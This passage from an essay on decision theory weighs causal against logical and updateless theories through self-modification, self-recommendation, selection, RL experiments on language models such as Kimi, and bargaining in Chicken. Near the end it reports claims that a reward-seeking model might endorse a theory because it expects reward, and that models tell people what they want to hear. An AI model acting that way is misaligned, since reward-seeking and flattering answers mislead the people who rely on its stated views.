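The right-hand column shows the average winnings of an agent that has always followed LDT. In the last two rows, this agent meets a copy that also follows LDT.

### Where the match with LDT ends

Arbital puts the self-modified agent between CDT and updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses as if it controlled everything logically correlated with its decision, while the self-modified agent chooses as if it controlled only the correlated things that are causally downstream of its own creation. Any further agents it builds also use the date of its creation as their cutoff.

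The rule that the agent installs at m includes an instruction never to move the date, even if the agent gets another chance to rewrite itself. Without that instruction, an agent with a second chance at a later time n would reason as an ordinary causal decision theorist and treat all predictions made before n as settled, including those made between m and n. A predictor who examined the agent between m and n could foresee this and would leave the opaque box empty, whereas the agent at m wants that box full.

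The agent's knowledge at m also limits the match. In counterfactual mugging, suppose Omega examines the new agent after m. If the agent doesn't yet know at m how the coin landed, even if Omega has already tossed it, a rule of paying is worth $4,950. If the agent knows by m that the coin landed tails, it installs a rule of refusing, whereas an updateless agent would still pay. The self-modified agent is updateless only about what it learns after m.

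Other people may also respond to the decision rule itself, not just to the acts it produces. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers which rule an engineer should give an agent so that it gets the most utility over its lifetime. A causal decision theorist at m faces the same problem. Schwarz imagines someone who punishes users of functional decision theory by giving them only bad options and worse ones, while giving users of CDT excellent options. An engineer who expected this would not build a functional decision theorist, and a causal agent who expected it would have the same reason to keep using CDT.

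The second premise therefore holds only if every prediction or copy that matters depends causally on the rewriting, the agent has not yet learned anything that an updateless agent would disregard, and others care only about what the agent does.

The first condition can easily fail in bargaining, because the other side may already have fixed its demand. Suppose the other driver in Chicken chose before m, and the agent thinks she will dare with probability d. Daring is worth 5(1 − d) to the agent and swerving is worth 3(1 − d) + d, so it installs "dare" whenever d is below 2/3. An LDT agent would do the same if it thought she had reasoned independently. It would swerve if it thought her choice was the output of its own procedure, because both drivers get 3 if they swerve and 0 if they dare.

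### Committing broadly

Interstice described a broad commitment to pay in situations like counterfactual mugging as "essentially, acting like an LDT agent". Committing broadly makes sense on causal grounds for an agent that does not know what it will face.

Suppose the agent can think of 1,000 situations in which a commitment would be worth $4,950, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising. A separate commitment for one of them is worth $4.95 in expectation. If drafting each commitment costs $10 in time and trouble, none is worth making. A single clause covering all of them for the same $10 is worth about $4,940. The clause also covers situations the agent failed to think of.

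A list is better when the clause would bind the agent to acts it has no reason to want. "Act as LDT would" is such a clause, because it also applies to predictions made before m. Each time the agent faces one of those predictions in Newcomb's problem, the clause costs it $1,000 by its own causal reckoning. The agent can avoid this loss by committing to act as LDT would except where the prediction or copy does not depend on the commitment. The amended clause covers just as many kinds of situation without binding the agent when the prediction was made before m.

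A causal agent's motive to write the exception is the $1,000, but this motive can be weak because the agent may not know when the predictor examined it. If q is the probability that the predictor examined the agent after m, taking one box gains $979,000 with probability q and loses $1,000 otherwise, so it is better once q exceeds about 0.1%. An agent that rarely knows when a prediction was made will therefore behave almost exactly like an LDT agent in Newcomb's problem.

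Others might also find a rule without exceptions easier to check, and trust it more. The agent would have a causal reason to leave the exception out if the extra trust was worth more than the thousands it expected to lose on old predictions. Interstice needs some fact of this kind to get from a broad commitment to full LDT. Uncertainty about the future is not enough, because the amended clause handles it equally well.

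### Whether a theory recommends itself

CDT would replace itself, which may seem damning in its own right. The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised the general issue in 1982, in a passage that Meacham quotes. Choosing a decision theory for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a theory to that choice. A theory that selects itself is *self-recommending*.

Meacham makes the test more exact. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns an act to every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's probabilities, its values and the acts open to it. A theory recommends itself if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the theory ranks highest. He sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their values or make mistakes, because anyone might want to restrain such a future self.

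Causal and evidential decision theory both still fail. Evidential decision theory fails in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. An evidential decision theorist takes both boxes, and because the predictor foresees this, usually gets $1,000. Taking one box whatever one sees usually yields $1 million, so the theory ranks that strategy above its own.

For CDT, Meacham uses a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that all the offers are made within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking any single piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others.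 She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. A strategy of taking only the first hundred would give her almost 1.

So a causal decision theorist can have reason to rewrite itself even when nobody is predicting it and there is no acausal benefit to gain. Eve gains by restraining her own later choices, and she can want to do so without conceding anything to LDT. In Newcomb's problem, CDT ranks a one-boxing rule above its own for predictions that the rule can influence, but prefers its own rule for all others. In Meacham's case, where the prediction is made before the agent's birth, CDT recommends itself even though its followers end up poor.

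Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that a theory which fails the test cannot be correct. If it were correct, it would be right about which options are permissible, including its verdict that using the theory is impermissible. But it could hardly be irrational to use a theory whose verdicts are all correct. Pettigrew allows one exception, a theory too complicated for anyone to apply, and sets it aside by assuming that users always pick an option the theory permits.

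Pettigrew proves that Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory passes this test. In each problem the agent might face, the option with the highest expected utility is at least as good, by the agent's own probabilities, as whatever a rival theory would pick, so choosing this way is also at least as good on average across all the problems. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, likewise find that the choices Savage's theory recommends are always acceptable by its own standards, whereas this sometimes fails for theories that allow for attitudes to risk.

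The proof relies on Savage's assumption that the state of the world is independent of the option chosen, and Pettigrew leaves the causal and evidential versions for future work. The proof also assumes that a theory matters only through the options it picks. A predictor who examines the agent after m violates that assumption, because the agent's theory affects what is in the box before the agent chooses. The same gap weakens the argument that no correct theory can fail the test. A causal decision theorist can say that CDT is right about every choice between boxes, even though being known to choose that way leaves an agent worse off.

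That answer does not help with Satan's apple, where the damage comes entirely from Eve's own choices. Arntzenius and his co-authors blame her inability to bind herself rather than the theory. Meacham agrees that both causal and evidential decision theory would recommend themselves if she could bind herself. But he rejects the excuse because adding that option changes the problem, so it shows only that Eve would have been all right in a different situation. The excuse would be fair if Eve could not do well under any theory without binding herself, but under some theories she can.

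### Sophisticated and resolute choosers

One way to save Eve is resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser settles on the best plan and carries it out, even when a fresh calculation would favour something else. A sophisticated chooser works backwards, predicting what it will want to do at each later point and considering only plans that it will actually follow. A naive chooser picks the best plan without asking whether it will stick to it.

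Before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, a naive causal decision theorist plans to pay if it loses, but it refuses once it has lost. A sophisticated one foresees that it would refuse, so it never plans to pay. A resolute one plans to pay and follows through.

Sylvester Kollin, Wei Dai and Martín Soto discussed this difference online. Soto had called CDT and EDT dynamically unstable because their followers want to commit to paying but don't pay if they haven't committed. Kollin objected that a sophisticated chooser doesn't pay either, yet is consistent in the standard sense because it never abandons a plan. Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, suggested asking whether an agent that could switch to any decision theory would keep its own. A sophisticated chooser would not, because before the toss it would turn itself into an agent that pays. Kollin connected this test with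 self-recommendation and agreed that sophisticated choice might well fail it, though he thought the answer could depend on how one interprets the test.

Soto then explained that he calls a theory stable if it always recommends the same actions as its resolute version. Kollin replied that this seemed to beg the question and asked whether instability in that sense was a fault at all. His doubt is reasonable, because any theory that sometimes makes commitments useful is unstable by Soto's definition, and defenders of CDT already admit that commitments are useful.

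At m, the causal agent is a sophisticated chooser. It predicts what its present procedure would do later, dislikes the result, and installs a new rule because it can rely on that rule to work. From then on, it acts as a resolute chooser who formed its plan at m.

Meacham's "committal decision theory" tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do, judged by its initial probabilities and values, whether or not it ever had the chance. Unlike McClennen's proposal, he notes, this requires no willpower and no earlier act of commitment. The causal version in effect moves m back to the start of the agent's life. An agent that follows it pays Omega if the examination and the toss both come later than that, but still takes both boxes if the prediction came before its birth. Meacham leaves open whether the "initial" probabilities are the agent's first actual ones or those it ought to have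 had with no evidence at all, and the two can support different policies.

His committal decision theory has a drawback for people who won't carry out their plans. Suppose a woman with a drinking problem would enjoy an evening at the bar if she stayed sober, but expects to give in once there. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under committal decision theory she should go. A sophisticated chooser would stay home because she expects to drink if she goes. Resolve helps only those who will keep it, so the causal agent at m wants to install a rule rather than merely form a plan.

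### Has such an agent given up CDT?

Chris Leong thought that CDT is losing if causal agents often rewrite themselves. In a comment on DiGiovanni's post, he added that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on their theory, probably expected LDT agents to come about through such rewriting.

DiGiovanni answered with the comparison to consequentialism. It depends on the distinction between a standard of rightness, the criterion for what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, the method an agent uses to decide. A consequentialist who follows rules has changed only the procedure. Likewise, an agent that installs a new rule for its causal benefits still uses CDT as its standard.

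Parfit discussed theories that go further and imply that everyone should stop believing them. He called such theories self-effacing, and denied that this makes them false. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines that Satan rules the universe and makes belief in the best theory of rationality have bad effects by that theory's own standards. People would then have reason to believe something else, but the theory would still be the best one. Parfit's conclusion is the opposite of Pettigrew's. The two can be reconciled if failing the test counts against a theory when the harm comes from the choices it recommends, as with Eve, but not when it comes from how others treat people who believe it.

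DiGiovanni's analogy fits some cases better than others. A person who has signed a contract still reasons causally when the time comes to pay, but someone who has replaced their whole decision procedure may no longer consult CDT about anything. CDT explains why they adopted the new rule, but if they have forgotten that reason, it would be odd to say they still hold CDT. Leong's description fits that agent well enough, as long as one doesn't infer that it has become an LDT agent. It still responds to predictions made before m as CDT recommended.

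Defenders of LDT can also argue that much of CDT's appeal comes from the principle that one should never choose an act that is certain to make things worse. The self-modified agent breaks this principle whenever it hands over $100 after tails. It then seems to be left with updateless decision theory plus an arbitrary date, which Arbital describes as having "magical significance" for the agent. LDT's defenders can ask why the agent should keep the date.

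The causal agent at m has a reason to include the date, because it separates what the new rule can influence from what it cannot. Dropping the date would cost $1,000 for every old prediction and bring no benefit by CDT's standards. The new agent may find the date strange, but its own rule gives it no reason to remove it. An outsider choosing a theory from scratch is not bound by either agent's rule. For the outsider, the principle against making things worse conflicts with the wish for a theory that never recommends its own replacement, and the fact that causal agents would rewrite themselves does not settle which to give up.

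Real agents may be closer to the outsider. Vladimir Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging problem, replied to Leong that whatever adopts a decision theory probably had no clear position on CDT beforehand, and that some descendant of functional decision theory might be its first definite theory. Leong agreed that this was a good point. An agent with that history has no date m and no causal parent whose exceptions it inherited. It may be a full LDT agent, but not because a causal decision theorist had reason to become one.

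## Whether selection favours agents who follow logical decision theories

Training, evolution or competition with rivals will determine the habits of an agent that starts out with no decision theory. Interstice's first premise depends on such a process. If causal agents must either commit to LDT's policies or lose resources to agents who follow them, then agents who act on LDT should come to hold most of the resources, whether or not they began as causal agents.

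People who say that LDT "wins" may mean that it scores best by its own measure of success, that its followers gain more money or power than causal decision theorists do, or that intelligent agents will endorse it after thinking it through. The first premise depends on the claim about money and power. DiGiovanni grants that LDT does best by its own measure but has seen no good argument for the other two claims.

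### Riches as a measure of rationality

One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so clever. David Lewis, a philosopher and two-boxer, answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had the chance of a million and took all the money there was. He thought the argument ended in a standoff, since each side can explain the one-boxers' wealth in its own terms.

Yudkowsky and Soares, as Schwarz describes them, judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent, while a causal decision theorist asks what difference the act itself makes. DiGiovanni gives another example of how the choice of measure can determine the result. Hintze (2014) argued that updateless decision theory succeeds more often than its rivals, but defined success as maximising expected utility ex ante, which an updateless agent does by definition.

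Lewis defends two-boxing as rational but concedes that one-boxers end up richer. A process that selects the richest agents will therefore favour one-boxers, whether or not one-boxing is rational. A causal decision theorist who wants to survive such a process needs to commit in advance to one-boxing wherever a predictor may be at work, which is DiGiovanni's answer.

### Alice and Bob

Soares gives an example without a predictor, which DiGiovanni quotes. Alice and Bob both know that the market will offer one of two trades, each with probability one half. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other their positions are reversed. Although they are not allowed to compensate each other, Soares holds that logical decision theorists can simply agree to accept whichever trade comes up.

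Suppose that a trade goes through only if the person who would lose the dollar accepts it. For each of them, accepting both trades is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1 = $499,999.50

before the offer. Once the market has offered the trade that costs Bob a dollar, accepting it brings him nothing. A causal decision theorist who has made no commitment refuses. Alice would have refused in his place, so neither of them ever gets the million.

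DiGiovanni asks when Bob came to follow LDT. If he committed to it before the offer, a causal decision theorist could have made a suitable commitment at the same time. But the commitment has to influence Alice. If Bob binds himself and it doesn't affect what she does, all he gets is a 50% chance of losing a dollar. He should bind himself on condition that she does the same, which gives each of them an expected gain of $499,999.50 through ordinary causation.

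If Bob turns to LDT only when he sees the losing trade, he needs a separate reason to think that Alice's decision depends on the same reasoning as his. DiGiovanni doesn't think that consulting the same theory on paper is enough, and he asks why anyone should expect the two procedures to be so closely linked that their decisions determine each other.

This trade requires much less entanglement than that. Let a be the probability that Alice would accept a losing trade, supposing that Bob's procedure outputs "accept", and let b be the same probability supposing that it outputs "refuse". By Bob's prior, a policy of accepting beats a policy of refusing by

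0.5 × (a − b) × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,

which is positive if a exceeds b by more than one in a million. An updateless Bob would therefore accept on a very faint link. The required link is the ratio of what he gives up to what he stands to gain, so it rises quickly as the stakes become more equal. An agent who gives up $60 on one occasion in the hope of $100 on another needs a difference of 0.6. Bargainers usually face stakes of that second kind, and whether their decisions are linked so closely is a question for a later section. Selection also responds to the link that actually exists. If Alice would refuse whatever Bob does, accepting costs him a dollar each time, however reasonable his belief in the link was.

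DiGiovanni's question about timing leaves out a Bob who has always followed LDT. This Bob does not need to foresee the trade, whereas a causal decision theorist must either foresee it or have made a commitment broad enough to cover it. He has an advantage over causal agents who failed to commit, provided the people he deals with are linked to him as he supposes.

### Being the sort of agent whom others treat well

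DiGiovanni thinks selection favours agents whose observed character leads others to treat them well. He expects competition to work against agents who do what would have helped if they had been able to shape others' beliefs, when in fact they had no such opportunity. One example is an agent who pays Omega without having had a chance to commit. Interstice replied that agents who won't commit to paying end up with less.

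Whether payers do better than refusers depends on how Omega makes its predictions. Suppose Omega accurately predicts what each member of a large population would do and tosses a separate coin for each. Payers then average $4,950 and refusers get nothing, whether the payers chose to be payers or were born that way. If Omega instead cannot tell the two types apart and makes the same prediction about everyone, both types receive the same money on heads, but payers lose $100 on tails and so end up $50 behind on average. Interstice is right about the first population and DiGiovanni about the second.

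Most real cases lie between these, because people can judge one another's dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier called such people "translucent" and worked out how good their judgement must be. He compared "straightforward maximisers", who defect whenever it benefits them, with "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with people they believe are also constrained maximisers and defect against everyone else.

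His condition uses three quantities. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, the constrained maximiser is fooled and exploited with probability q. The share of constrained maximisers in the population is r. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (5 for exploiting, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 0 for being exploited), the average payoffs are

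constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: 1 + 4rq.

Constrained maximisers do better when

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other at least two and a half times as often as they fall for a cheat. The ratio must exceed 6.5 if they make up a tenth of the population, and 51.5 if they make up a hundredth. A cooperative disposition can therefore survive where it is common but have great difficulty spreading when it is rare. It can also lose its advantage if cheats learn to look honest. In an evenly divided population, constrained maximisers do well with p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, but they do worse than cheats if more convincing deception raises q to 0.4.

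Gauthier's condition supports DiGiovanni's account, because if nobody can detect a disposition, p and q are equal and the condition fails for every value of r. The condition also partly supports interstice's view, since the disposition can benefit an agent even when others are much less accurate than Omega.

Economists have asked the same question about preferences. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models a large population whose members are randomly paired to play a game. Each player acts on its own preferences, but the game's actual payoffs determine how many descendants it has, so preferences that lead to high payoffs spread. In this model, an outcome is stable if no small group of newcomers with different preferences could do better than the residents and displace them.

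If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give a higher payoff if everyone used it. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore unstable. A few newcomers could defect against the residents, as the residents do among themselves, and cooperate with one another. They would never do worse than the residents and would sometimes do better. If preferences are hidden, the newcomers cannot recognise each other, so they cannot limit their cooperation to one another. A stable outcome must then be an equilibrium of the underlying game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. For outcomes in which players do not randomise, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that both conclusions largely hold when observation is almost perfect or almost absent. However, some inefficient outcomes that are stable under complete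 secrecy may become unstable with even a slight chance of observation.

The theorem also applies to Chicken. When preferences are hidden, the only candidate for a stable outcome is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each driver dares two-thirds of the time and averages about 1.67 points. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must give each driver 3 points, the most they can get if both use the same strategy. So selection can favour agents who avoid a bargaining failure, which is some support for interstice. But this result requires the drivers to see each other's preferences before they choose, and the theorem gives only a necessary condition for stability, so it doesn't guarantee that a population will reach a stable outcome.

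None of these players uses LDT. They all respond to what they expect the other to do, and only their preferences evolve. A causal decision theorist who visibly enjoys cooperating with other cooperators does as well in the model as anyone else. When players can observe each other's preferences, selection can therefore favour cooperative behaviour without favouring a particular decision theory.

### Average winnings and typical winnings

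In the population of payers and refusers, Omega tossed a separate coin for each agent. It matters a good deal for selection whether agents share their luck. Suppose that Omega pays out on a one-in-twenty chance instead of an even one. A policy of paying is still worth having ex ante, since

0.05 × $10,000 − 0.95 × $100 = $405.

If each agent has its own draw, a large group of payers will almost certainly be richer on average than a group of refusers. If a single draw decides for everybody, there is a 95% chance that every payer ends up $100 poorer than every refuser, so someone looking at the surviving agents in a typical world would find that refusing had been more profitable.

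The mathematician John Kelly found a similar gap between average and typical results when he studied repeated bets in the 1950s. Suppose a gambler can stake any part of her wealth, at even odds, on an event with a 60% chance. She maximises her expected wealth by staking everything every time. After 20 rounds, her expected wealth is about 38 times her starting sum, but only because she has about a one in 27,000 chance of winning every bet and becoming enormously rich. Otherwise she is broke. Under Kelly's rule, she stakes a fifth of her wealth each time and typically ends up with about one and a half times her starting sum. After many rounds, nearly all the gamblers still playing will be cautious bettors.

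Like the bolder gambler, an updateless agent accepts losses in the world it turns out to inhabit in return for gains in worlds that might have been. If the losses are large and such agents all win or lose together, most possible worlds will contain few of them. Defenders can answer that the bold policy still has the higher expected total, because the rare worlds in which it succeeds hold most of the wealth. They can add that an agent who cares about that total has no reason to mind being rare in the typical world. This is a fair defence of the policy, but defenders who rely on it give up the prediction that such agents will end up in charge.

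A further gap arises because the agent evaluates policies by its prior, while selection depends on how those policies perform in the actual world. An updateless agent who expected Omega but lives among beings like No-mega, who reward refusal, will keep paying and losing, whereas an agent who revises its policy as it learns can stop.

### How often such cases arise

Even a large advantage in Newcomb's problem would matter little if nobody faced similar problems. Soares argues that such problems are common, using trust as an example in addition to the job interview. A person's trustworthiness affects both how they will act and their fleeting facial expressions, which others use to decide whether to rely on them.

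DiGiovanni answers with the tickle defence, as he did for the job candidate. The name comes from the smoking lesion problem, in which the lesion that causes cancer also causes an urge, or "tickle", to smoke. A smoker who notices the urge already has evidence of the lesion, and lighting a cigarette adds no more. Similarly, people who know how trustworthy they are learn nothing more about their expressions from what they decide to do. DiGiovanni adds that seriously considering a dishonest act may produce the tell-tale expression, in which case the connection is causal.

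How well the defence works depends on how well people know themselves. Suppose trustworthy people act honestly 90% of the time and look honest 90% of the time, while untrustworthy people do each 10% of the time. Suppose also that acting honestly and looking honest are connected only through a person's type. The table shows the probability people should assign to having looked honest, given how they acted and how confident they were beforehand that they were trustworthy.

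| Prior confidence in being trustworthy | After acting honestly | After acting dishonestly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.0% | 18.0% | 64.0 points |
| 95% | 89.5% | 64.3% | 25.2 points |
| 99% | 89.9% | 83.3% | 6.6 points |
| 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | none |

An evidential decision theorist who values looking honest at $10,000 and could gain $1,000 by cheating will not cheat at 95% confidence, because the evidence against cheating is worth about $2,500. At 99% confidence that evidence is worth only about $660, so they will cheat. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that people have enough insight into their motives to remove any effect large enough to guide a decision, and he would not call a problem Newcomb-like if only a weaker effect remained. By these figures people would need a great deal of insight, so the defence is less secure for those who are unsure of their own characters.

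The disagreement matters less for selection than for the theory of choice. Trustworthy people in this example do better because others can see that they are trustworthy, whether or not they themselves think about what their acts reveal. DiGiovanni's account already allows for this kind of advantage.

### What learning algorithms reinforce

Machine learning shows more directly which choices a selective process favours. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and the algorithm increases the probability of those that brought more reward. DiGiovanni points out that some such algorithms select for causal behaviour in Newcomb-like problems.

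His main evidence is *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* by Bell and colleagues (2021). They study value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and mostly choose the one with the highest estimate. The environment may respond to the learner's policy as well as its action, as Newcomb's predictor does, and the learner must keep trying every action now and then. Under these assumptions, they prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning that its chosen actions are the best available given that the environment has already responded to the policy.

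One-boxing fails that test. Suppose a learner takes one box 95% of the time and the predictor, who knows this, fills the opaque box 95% of the time. The action the learner tries on a given occasion does not affect whether the box is full. Taking one box therefore pays $950,000 on average, and taking both pays $951,000. As the learner shifts towards taking both, the predictor fills the box less often, but taking both still pays $1,000 more. If the learner ends up taking one box only 5% of the time, its average reward has fallen to about $51,000, even though at every step it moved towards the action that had paid more.

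The computer scientist Scott Garrabrant described a similar process, in which an agent that begins with a decision theory favouring cooperation can still learn to defect. The agent is an evidential decision theorist that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them with experience. It plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Even if the agent starts by cooperating, it sometimes defects at random to learn. The opponent cannot foresee these random defections, so the agent gains from them and learns to defect. The opponent then comes to expect defection, but by then the agent regards the opponent's behaviour as independent of its own, so it keeps defecting.

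*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) tested whether such training also changes what a language model says about decision theory. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 was given 32 stories in which it played against another instance of itself. In one, two stallholders at a fair must each hold or slash their prices. Each copy earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 points (10 in some stories) and the other lost 1. The algorithm sampled 16 answers to a story and scored each by its average result against the others. It then made each answer more or less likely according to how far its score was above or below the group's average.

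If 90% of the answers in a large group cooperate, a cooperator scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 and a defector scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The algorithm therefore reinforces defection, even though answers score 1 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect. After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked for the correct decision theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

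One reader of the post thought that a procedure that lowers the average reward had gone wrong. Others replied that standard algorithms improve a policy against opponents whose behaviour they treat as fixed, and that the trained model would do better than the old one against any given opponent. The experimenters warn that they chose an unusually simple setting to make the effect easy to observe. They cannot say how large it would be in commercial training, and other training might easily override it.

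The result is also weaker evidence against LDT than it looks. The algorithm reinforces an answer only to the extent that it outscores the rest of its group, so a group in which everyone cooperates gets no more reinforcement than one in which everyone defects. An agent that understood this and wanted to be reinforced would have no reason to cooperate under any decision theory. One commenter who usually prefers functional decision theory thought it should probably recommend defection here too.

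Other selection procedures may have the opposite effect. An "evolution strategy" makes small random changes to a whole model and keeps the changes that lead to higher scores. If both players in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma receive the same change, a change towards cooperation raises their combined score, so the procedure can favour it. A commenter suggested that this kind of training would also teach a model to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, since the driver could run the model to find out whether it would pay. Another reader imagined many separate populations, with the most successful expanding into the others' territory. Defectors would become more common within each population, but populations of cooperators would grow fastest. Nobody in the discussion could say which effect would be stronger.

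Companies can avoid the conflict by rewarding a team of copies for its total score. In Kimi's game, a copy that cooperates loses one point and gives the other copy two, so each act of cooperation raises the total by one. A causal decision theorist who cared about the total would also cooperate, so team rewards would favour cooperative systems, but we couldn't tell from their cooperation which decision theory they had learned. Two readers disagreed about which theory commercial pressure would favour. One expected it to produce the self-modified causal agent. The other expected it to push models towards evidential or functional decision theory, because models already associate those theories with cooperating in such games.

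### Whether intelligent reasoning leads to LDT

Selection might also favour LDT indirectly. If competition rewards general intelligence, and intelligent agents tend to accept LDT on reflection, LDT will spread even if it brings no advantage of its own. DiGiovanni objects that one-boxing is not the better answer by any neutral measure. An agent cannot settle by experiment which theory is right, as it could with bridge designs, because the theories disagree about what counts as success.

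Among language models, however, Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that those which did better on general tests, and on questions that test competence in decision theory, were more likely to take one box, according to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*. The post also tests models from early 2026 on Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, and reports that they take one box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend this combination, which differs from what EDT is usually taken to recommend. In the Kimi experiment's comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as their favourite in all 100 answers.

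Stronger models report less sympathy for CDT, which may seem odd if reinforcement learning favours causal behaviour. One of the benchmark's developers suggested that AI companies have not yet done much training of the relevant kind. Mallen, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a model which seeks reward might still endorse EDT in a philosophical discussion if it expects a reward for doing so. A sceptical reader of the Kimi post argued that models tell people what they think those people want to hear, and that anyone who brings up functional decision theory probably likes it. Models also learn from much of the same writing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among philosophers who each worked the problem out alone.

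Language models vary more in how they play games than in their opinions. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a similarity of 80%, but not at all at 100%, and GPT-4o was inconsistent throughout. Each figure comes from only ten samples.

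Kundu and colleagues offer a simple model of this reasoning. Let b be the probability that the other player would change its move if the agent changed its own. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, two cooperators get 3 each. An agent who always defects gets 1 if the other player follows and 5 if it does not, for an expected payoff of 5 − 4b, so always defecting is no better than cooperating once b reaches one half. The model also lets an agent defect occasionally, which is harder to deter. With a small probability d of defecting, the agent gains about 2d from exploiting the other player and loses about 3bd from being exploited. Cooperation is therefore stable only once b reaches two thirds. When b is 0, the model reduces to ordinary game theory, in which each player treats the other's move as fixed.

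In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoffs, and when similarity was high, they more often argued that two similar reasoners would choose alike. But cooperation hardly depended on what the similarity score measured, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. An agent that cooperates because of a meaningless score is treating its decision as linked to another agent's when it isn't, and a rival who noticed this could supply such a score and then defect.

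## Why two updateless agents can still make incompatible demands

Interstice's third premise is that agents who act as LDT recommends have no bargaining problems, whether they came to act that way through selection, self-modification or an early commitment. The game of Chicken from the opening section is enough to test the premise.

### Two drivers who each expect the other to swerve

In that game, daring pays 5 or 0 and swerving pays 3 or 1, depending on whether the other driver swerves or dares. Let s be the probability that the other driver swerves. Daring is then worth 5s and swerving is worth 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s, so daring is better when

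5s > 1 + 2s, which means s > 1/3.

Suppose two updateless drivers each have a prior probability s = 0.6 that the other will swerve. For each of them, daring has an expected value of 3.0 and swerving has an expected value of 2.2, so both adopt a policy of daring. They crash, and each gets 0. Neither made a mistake by its own standards, since each chose the policy with the highest expected value under its prior.

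DiGiovanni describes two updateless agents as being back in simultaneous Chicken. A driver who waits to see the other's demand and then chooses the best response has no bargaining power, because an opponent who knows this will dare. An updateless driver can protect itself by choosing a policy that ignores the other's demand. If both drivers do this, neither responds to the other, and they are in the same position as two ordinary drivers who choose at the same moment.

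DiGiovanni adds that the two agents are not guaranteed to start from the same prior. Even a shared prior may not prevent incompatible demands, since both drivers could have taken the figure of 0.6 from the same statistics about how often people swerve. They also need the right beliefs about how their choices are related. The table gives the value of each policy under three such beliefs.

| What a driver believes about the other | Daring | Swerving |
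|---|---|---|
| She chooses independently and swerves with probability 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| She predicts this driver's policy and makes her best reply | 5 | 1 |
| She runs the same procedure and will choose the same move | 0 | 3 |

LDT allows for all three beliefs, and only the last one leads a driver to swerve. A driver who believes the other is a predictor also believes in an acausal link, but this link makes daring more attractive, because the driver expects its own policy to make the other give way. If both drivers believe the other is such a predictor, both dare and both are wrong. The dependence between decisions that helps LDT agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore make them more aggressive in Chicken.

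Interstice's premise holds up better if the drivers think they reason even moderately alike. Suppose the other driver makes the same choice as this one with probability k, and otherwise swerves with probability 0.6 whatever this one does. Daring is worth 3.0 × (1 − k) and swerving is worth 3k + 2.2 × (1 − k), so swerving is better once k exceeds about 0.21. Once k exceeds 0.4, swerving is better even for a driver who is certain that an independent opponent would swerve. These are modest requirements, but k is part of the prior, and a driver who hopes to exploit the other has a reason to lower k by making its decision independent.

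Daring is also less attractive when a crash is worse. If each driver lost 20 points in a crash instead of getting 0, daring would be the better choice only when s exceeded 21/23, or about 91%. Two drivers who put s at 0.6 would then both swerve and get 3 each. This supports DiGiovanni's expectation that tough demands will not be the norm. However, he warns that agents with very different values from ours may not mind conflict as much, or may be extremely confident that others will back down.

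### Commitments that others see in time

Like the house buyer's bet, a commitment to dare helps only if the other driver learns of it in time. If she sees the first driver throw his steering wheel out of the window, and then does what is best for herself, she swerves and he gets 5. If she doesn't see it in time, committing to dare is worth 5s to him, the same as daring without a commitment. When s is 0.6, being seen raises the value of daring from 3 to 5, so the whole causal benefit of the commitment is 2 points. If she has already bound herself to dare, she sees his commitment too late for it to help either of them.

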